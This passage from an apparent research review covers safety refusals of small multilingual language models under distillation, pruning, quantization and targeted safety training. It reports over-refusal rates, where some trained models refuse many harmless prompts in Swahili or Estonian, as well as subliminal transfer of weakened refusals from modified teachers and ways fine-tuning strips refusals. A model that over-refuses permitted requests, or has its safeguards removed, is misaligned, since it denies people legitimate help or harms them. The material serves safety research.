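Unlike a triggered refusal, a general weakening of refusals can pass from teacher to student through written answers. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter teachers by changing their activations, then trained students on the teachers' answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. With the strongest change, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave harmful answers to 92% of harmful requests and its student to 60%. For Llama 2, the figures were 97% and 33%. When the teachers were unmodified, the figure was 6% for the Qwen2.5 student and 2%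 for the Llama 2 student.

A student model doesn't always inherit a mild fault from its teacher. When the Llama teacher gave harmful answers 45% of the time, its student did so only 5% of the time. The Qwen student inherited some of the weakness at much lower levels. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that use tools. Unsafe habits passed to students through filtered data, but a habit that depended on a trigger did not.

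Even when distillation transfers refusals to a small model, they may not last. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher that had acquired its safety in post-training. The student's average attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 15.8% after further fine-tuning. The refusals lasted better when the teacher had learned safety during pretraining and guided the student on answers the student had written. A developer who adapts a distilled model for a new language could therefore remove its refusals, even if they had passed every test at release.

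Distillation can also make small models safer when that is its main purpose. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes how to pass a guard model's judgement to models meant for phones and similar devices. The student learns a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the user's text, while its own parameters stay fixed. This method greatly improved safety and used less than 1% more memory. The result again suggests that retraining the parameters is what puts existing refusals at risk.

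### Pruning and quantization

Developers also shrink models by pruning them, or removing some of their parts. When Mistral pruned a model, it kept the layers and dimensions that had the most effect on how the model processed a sample of text. If a sample contains little Swahili and few harmful requests, this kind of pruning could remove parts that matter mainly for refusing in Swahili.

The Ministral results show what happened to general knowledge after pruning and distillation, in languages with plenty of text. These are MMLU scores from before post-training:

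| | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Ministral 14B | Ministral 8B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0% | 79.4% | 76.1% | 70.7% |
| Five European languages | 78.8% | 76.9% | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| Chinese | 75.7% | 75.1% | 71.3% | 64.1% |
| Korean | 59.3% | 59.0% | 55.3% | 48.9% |

The 3B model lost 10 to 12 points in every row, so shrinking the model didn't noticeably favour English. Refusals could follow a different pattern. Safety tests of these models in several languages would be especially useful, because the three small models share a parent model, a teacher model and a training recipe.

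Quantization keeps all the parameters but stores each one less precisely. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested this on the original Tiny Aya Global in English, Korean, Chinese and Swahili. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cut memory use by about 62%. The share of answers to harmful prompts that the guard flagged rose on average by 2.9 points with one 4-bit format, NF4, and by a negligible 0.2 points with another.

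Storing the original model in 4-bit NF4 added 5.5 points in English and 2.1 in Swahili, so the damage wasn't concentrated in the language with the least text. Only the English increase was statistically detectable. After the harmless fine-tuning, NF4 added more in Swahili (4.8 points) than in English (1.1). These differences are small, and the figures for the original model come from a single run. Still, in Korean, the fine-tuning added 12.7 points, much more than NF4 did.

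Phones may need stronger compression than this. Google DeepMind offers phone versions of Gemma 4 that mix 2-bit and 4-bit parameters, which shrinks the smallest model from 4.6 GB to 0.8 GB. It trains the models to work at low precision and reports little loss of quality. Without such training, 2-bit storage can noticeably degrade a model. When Nikkumbh and colleagues stored six of Tiny Aya's layers at 2 bits and kept the three most important for refusals at 8 bits, the guard flagged 10.0% of answers to harmful prompts, compared with 7.0% at a uniform 4 bits. The model also refused 18.8% of harmless English prompts, up from 8.4%. This single exploratory run suggests that protecting the layers most involved in refusals isn't enough if the rest of the model gets much worse.

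## Can a small model be made consistent across languages without making it larger?

A small model can be made largely consistent across languages without making it larger. After further safety training in 44 languages, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of translated HarmBench prompts, a lower rate than the released 70B versions of Llama and Apertus. Other methods get good results by reusing the safety that a small model already has in English. Small models therefore have enough capacity to refuse harmful prompts in most languages. But some of these methods made the models refuse more harmless questions or do worse at maths, and safety is still weaker in some languages with little text.

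### More safety data in more languages

Neuwinger and colleagues built the training part of MSafeTemp with the same templates as the tests described earlier. One language model replaces the harmful words in an English prompt with labelled blanks, such as "illicit substance", and translates the resulting template. It then fills the blanks once with harmful terms and once with harmless ones. Because the template contains nothing harmful, the model is less likely to refuse to translate it. A second model checks the template, the translation and the finished prompts.

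Neuwinger and colleagues produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English prompts in WildGuardMix. A question about getting heroin through customs, for example, could become one about getting cheese through customs. The two prompts have the same form, so a model can't tell them apart without understanding the words that changed. The researchers kept 500 of the original prompts, and everything derived from them, for testing.

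They then trained several small models in two stages. The SFT stage used refusals of the harmful prompts, helpful answers to the harmless ones, and general instruction data. The DPO stage used pairs of the models' own answers. The table shows the results for released chat models. ASR and over-refusal are averages over the non-English languages in the HarmBench part of MSafeTemp, and GSM8K is the set of school maths questions.

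| | ASR: before | After SFT | After DPO | Over-refusal: before | After SFT | After DPO | GSM8K: before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 83.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% |

SFT removed most of the harmful answers, and DPO removed much of the over-refusal that SFT had added. Apertus ended up better on both measures, so it must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The trained Llama 8B also did better on both than the released Llama 3.3 70B, with an attack success rate of 2.0% against 5.3% and an over-refusal rate of 5.3% against 7.7%.

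Olmo's lower ASR came with a much larger increase in over-refusal outside English. The over-refusal rate stayed at about 10% in English but rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian. Human raters found that some of the "harmless" prompts are arguably harmful, but that can't easily explain why the rate rose so much in Swahili and not in English. Olmo seems to have learned to refuse a certain kind of question in these languages without learning to distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones.

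#### Why did the maths scores fall?

Llama lost 15.5 points on GSM8K and Apertus lost 11.9. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the general instruction data caused this, since it may have been worse for maths than the data the developers had used. The losses would also be expected if small models have to give up other abilities to make room for refusals in 44 languages.

Another of their experiments partly supports this. It started from models that had only been through pretraining and trained them on the safety data without the general instructions. After both stages, maths scores rose from 75.4% to 81.6% for Olmo and from 67.6% to 70.3% for Apertus 1.5. They fell by 6.2 points for the older Apertus and 6.8 for Llama, about half as much as in the chat models. Learning the refusals therefore doesn't always make a small model worse at maths, and much of the loss in the chat models probably came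 from overwriting the developers' training.

#### Languages missing from the training data

In the 16 HarmBench languages that the models didn't see in this training, ASR fell from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama, from 11.0% to 2.3% for Apertus and from 15.1% to 3.3% for Olmo. The final rates are at most 1.2 points higher than in the languages used for training.

Many of the 16 languages have a close relative in the training data, such as Croatian for Bosnian. Hausa and Zulu are harder cases. After training, Apertus had an ASR of 6.9% in Hausa and 9.7% in Zulu, compared with 1.2% to 1.4% in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, which were in the training data. Training on refusals in the language itself still made a large difference, and an 8B model could learn them in Yoruba.

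The next table shows the gap between the same five Western European and five African languages as before, calculated from each language's results.

| | Western European: before | After | African: before | After | Language gap: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 7.8% | 0.9% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 11.4 points | 3.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 1.2% | 17.6% | 3.7% | 6.1 points | 2.6 points |
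| Olmo 3 7B | 14.3% | 1.6% | 15.6% | 7.2% | 1.3 points | 5.6 points |

The trained Apertus and Llama models are safer in the African languages than the released 70B models of either family, which gave harmful answers there more than 10% of the time. (The starting figure for Apertus is uncertain. In the main comparison of models, the same 8B model averaged only 10.0% in these African languages, and most of the disagreement is in Amharic and Yoruba.)

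Olmo's gap grew because of Amharic, where its ASR rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though Amharic was in the training data. Its average ASR in the other four African languages was 3.2%. Perhaps the model was too weak in Amharic to give harmful answers before, and the training made it able to answer without making it refuse harmful requests. It refused none of the harmless Amharic prompts afterwards.

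The HarmBench prompts in this test came from the same process as the training data, so the test might make the trained models look safer than they are. MultiJail is a better check because native speakers translated its prompts. Llama's ASR also fell on MultiJail, from 3.3% to 0.9% outside English and from 4.3% to 1.7% in the low-resource languages. The drop is smaller in percentage points than on HarmBench because this judge rated few answers harmful even before training.

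### Teaching a model from its own English answers

If a small model already refuses a request in English, it may not need outside examples to learn to refuse it in Swahili. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* describes a way for a model to act as its own teacher:

1. The student copy of the model sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher copy sees the same request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
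3. One of the copies writes an answer. In the version described below, this is the student.
4. At each token, the student's parameters change so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters stay fixed.

The training needs translated requests but no example answers. The loss at each token is:

loss = w · Σ q(v) · log[q(v) / p(v)]

w = (1 − H / log K) · (1 − q(v\*))

- **p** and **q** are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for a token, as in the distillation formulas.
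- **v\*** is the token that the teacher thinks most likely.
- **H** is the entropy of the teacher's K most likely tokens, with K set to 32. It is 0 when the teacher is certain and log K when it finds all 32 equally likely.
- **w** is the weight of the token, before a final step that makes the weights in each answer average 1.

Suppose the teacher is nearly certain that the next word should be "cannot", so the first factor of w is 0.9. If the student gives that word a probability of 10%, w is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the student gives it 95%, w is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The training therefore concentrates on words where the teacher is confident in a refusal but the student is likely to depart from it.

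The training requests were only in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table shows results on MultiJail's ten languages and on MGSM, a set of maths questions in several languages. ASR here counts invalid answers as well as harmful ones.

| | ASR, ten languages: before | After | ASR, Swahili: before | After | MGSM: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 2.0% | 69.5% | 4.1% | 56.0% | 58.1% |
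| Llama 2 7B | 22.0% | 2.5% | 32.1% | 3.2% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3% | 5.9% | 99.1% | 33.3% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.7% | 10.0% | 94.9% | 67.6% | 64.9% | 74.0% |

The Llama 3 result is strong evidence against a hard capacity limit. The model kept the same number of parameters and learned from itself, and its attack success rate in Swahili fell by 65 points even though the training included no Swahili.

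Qwen3 did much worse in Swahili, but mostly because it can't write the language. In the version where the teacher writes the answers, 57.1% of its Swahili answers were invalid and only 6.7% were harmful. The model reasoned safely in English and then failed to produce a proper Swahili answer. Most of the answers behind the 94.9% ASR that remained in Swahili after DPO (see the section on preference tuning) were probably nonsense too. Training on more Swahili text might fix this, but more refusal training won't.

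The teacher's reasoning was important. Llama 3's score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2% when the researchers gave the teacher the English request and told it to reason, but fell to 18.6% when they gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead. None of these tests measures over-refusal.

### Training only the safety neurons

Retraining a whole model can disturb abilities unrelated to safety, so Zhang and colleagues, in the retraining experiment mentioned earlier, changed only the safety neurons for English, about half a percent of the parameters. They trained these on 802 harmful English prompts with refusals, plus translations of both.

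Training only the safety neurons reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail from 31.5% to 2.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.9% to 1.6% for Gemma 2 9B and from 19.9% to 8.8% for Qwen3 8B. Training all the parameters on the same data reduced ASR nearly as much in Llama and Qwen, but lowered Gemma's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 79.0% to 12.9%. Gemma scored 79.4% when only the safety neurons were trained.

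The results depended on both the choice of neurons and the choice of training languages. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons left Llama's ASR at 13.1%, and training the English safety neurons on English data alone raised Gemma's ASR to 23.5%. A shared mechanism is evidently not enough without examples that connect other languages to it.

Those examples don't have to cover every language. When Zhang and colleagues left Bengali out of Llama's training data, the model's ASR in Bengali still fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one test and from 72.9% to 15.2% on another. With Bengali included, it fell to about 6% or less on both. The pattern was the same in MSafeTemp, where refusals spread to new languages but direct training worked better in the harder ones.

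All the training examples were refusals, so there is an obvious risk that the trained model will refuse harmless requests too. Zhang and colleagues give examples of harmless requests that it still answers, but examples can't show how often it refuses such requests.

### Correcting a model while it runs

Aziz and colleagues change the model's activations without changing its parameters. Their correction uses the classifier described earlier, which is trained on ten high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the new language. If the classifier flags a prompt as harmful, the correction moves the activation along the harmfulness direction; otherwise, it removes that direction from the activation.

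In the earlier invented example, the model refused only prompts that scored above 4, so it answered a harmful Swahili prompt that scored 3.0. The classifier would learn that 3.0 is high for Swahili, and the push would raise the score above 4.

Across the three models and six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The table shows refusal selectivity, the difference between the two rates.

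| | Before | High-resource examples only | With 64 examples in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 points | 38.6 points | 42.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 points | 19.0 points | 41.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 points | 75.6 points | 79.6 points |

Qwen and Gemma gained most of the benefit without examples in the new language, but Llama got worse until it had them. The correction barely changed general knowledge scores and slowed the models by only about 1% to 2%.

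The method doesn't work in every language. Even with the extra examples, Qwen refused only 32.2% of harmful prompts in Amharic. In Yoruba it refused 87.2% of them, but also 48.6% of the harmless ones. The model probably understands these two languages least, and moving a cut-off can't supply knowledge it lacks. The method also requires control over how the model runs, so someone who downloads the model can leave the correction out.

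### Answering through English

A simpler approach is to translate the request into English, let the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. This helped Llama 8B in low-resource languages but did little for Llama 70B.

The RefusEU results suggest that this is because translation can make a model only about as safe as it already is in English. It therefore helps a small model with good English refusals much more than a model that is already consistent across languages. The released 8B had an ASR of 18.5% in the low-resource languages and 0.6% in English, so perfect translation could remove about 18 points. The 70B had an ASR of 4.4% in the low-resource languages and 3.3% in English, so translation could remove only about 1 point.

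Translating each request into English and the reply back adds two steps to every exchange, and a separate translation model takes up memory on a phone. If the small model does the translation itself, it will translate worst in the languages where it most needs help. A poor translation can hide the harm in a request or make a harmless one look suspicious. Self-distillation avoids translation at run time because the model uses the English version only during training.

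### Designing a small model for many languages

The methods above repair models that developers trained mainly for a few languages, but Cohere built Tiny Aya for 70 languages from the start. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tiny Aya* how they balanced the languages at each stage.

The developers began with the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. A tokenizer built mostly on English breaks Khmer or Amharic into many tiny pieces, so they gave languages with little text more weight when building theirs. They also gave these languages extra weight in pretraining and included instruction-style data in all 70 languages near the end of that stage.

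For post-training, the team translated prompts into the missing languages and collected answers from three larger models. One of these models, Cohere's Command A, then combined the best parts of their answers into a single answer, with instructions to keep it safe and helpful. The team also trained separate versions for different regions, then merged their parameters with those of the global version. Merging made the regional versions safer.

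Here are the results for the global version and other small models. The first two columns show the share of safe answers on MultiJail, with invalid answers counted as unsafe. The other two show results on XSTest, a set of harmless and harmful English prompts.

| | Safe, worst language | Safe, average of ten | Harmless English prompts refused | Harmful English prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
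| Tiny Aya Global | 87.0% | 91.1% | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.9% | 88.7% | 3.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 53.7% | 88.6% | 2.8% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.6% | 85.8% | 4.0% | 32.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 19.5% | 66.2% | 1.2% | 71.0% |

Tiny Aya is the most consistent of these models, and it is nearly as safe in its worst language as it is on average. It gave safe answers to 94% of the Swahili prompts, while Qwen3 4B gave invalid answers to 91% of them and harmful answers to 7%.

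Qwen3's low average comes almost entirely from Swahili. In the other nine languages, it gave safe answers about 95% of the time, slightly more often than Tiny Aya. Tiny Aya's advantage is therefore mainly that it can handle Swahili, as its designers intended. Tiny Aya's scores may also be slightly too high, because Command A helped write the training data and then judged the MultiJail answers.

Salamanca and colleagues found that the models were safest in a language when supervised fine-tuning included data in that language. They write that a model needs to be trained on Swahili prompts with safe answers to answer safely in Swahili. The finding fits the training explanation and comes from a model less than half the size of Llama 8B.

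Tiny Aya scored 52.8% on maths questions in 35 languages, compared with 60.9% for Qwen3 4B and 62.5% for Qwen3.5 4B. In the African languages, however, it scored 39.2%, compared with 6.3% and 20.9% for the two Qwen models. A small model seems able to perform more evenly across languages by giving up some performance in the languages it would otherwise do best in. The Qwen models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

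Nor do its refusals necessarily last, as the fine-tuning experiments by Nikkumbh and colleagues showed.

### Do small models pay more for safety?

Safety training can make answers worse without causing a refusal. For example, a model may answer a harmless question about medicines but leave out the useful details. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this by comparing safety-trained models with versions whose refusals they had removed. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a judge model chose the more helpful answer. The safety cost is how often the judge preferred the version without refusals.

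One study tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B in English and five other languages. Performance dropped clearly more outside English for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, while the drop varied less between languages for Llama. Refusals explained little of the drop on two of the three question sets. When both versions answered, the judge's preference depended mostly on how useful and complete the answers were.

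In Qwen3, by contrast, safety training reduced helpfulness less in several other languages than in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the training often failing to take effect in those languages, which left the answers more helpful but less safe. A small loss of helpfulness is desirable only if the model still refuses harmful requests.

The main test excluded small models because they follow instructions less well outside English, which would have been hard to separate from the effect of safety training. Yoon and colleagues did train two versions of Qwen3 8B that differed only in whether 20,000 of their examples were English safety data or ordinary instructions. The penalty from safety training was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. For the released Qwen3 32B, it was 57.4% in English and averaged 47.9% in the other four languages. The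 penalty was largest in English at both sizes, but the 8B and 32B models had different safety training, so comparing them can't show whether size changes the penalty.

The Llama models trained on RefusEU are a closer match, although they also started from different versions of Llama. The test of short, harmless tasks scored answers from 1 to 5, so losses can be compared as percentages of the score above the minimum of 1. After training on English refusals alone, the 8B model lost 87% in low-resource languages and the 70B model lost 21%. After training on all 12 languages, they lost 32% and 27%. The small model lost far more than the large one when the safety data was only in English, but only slightly more when the data covered the languages it would be used in.
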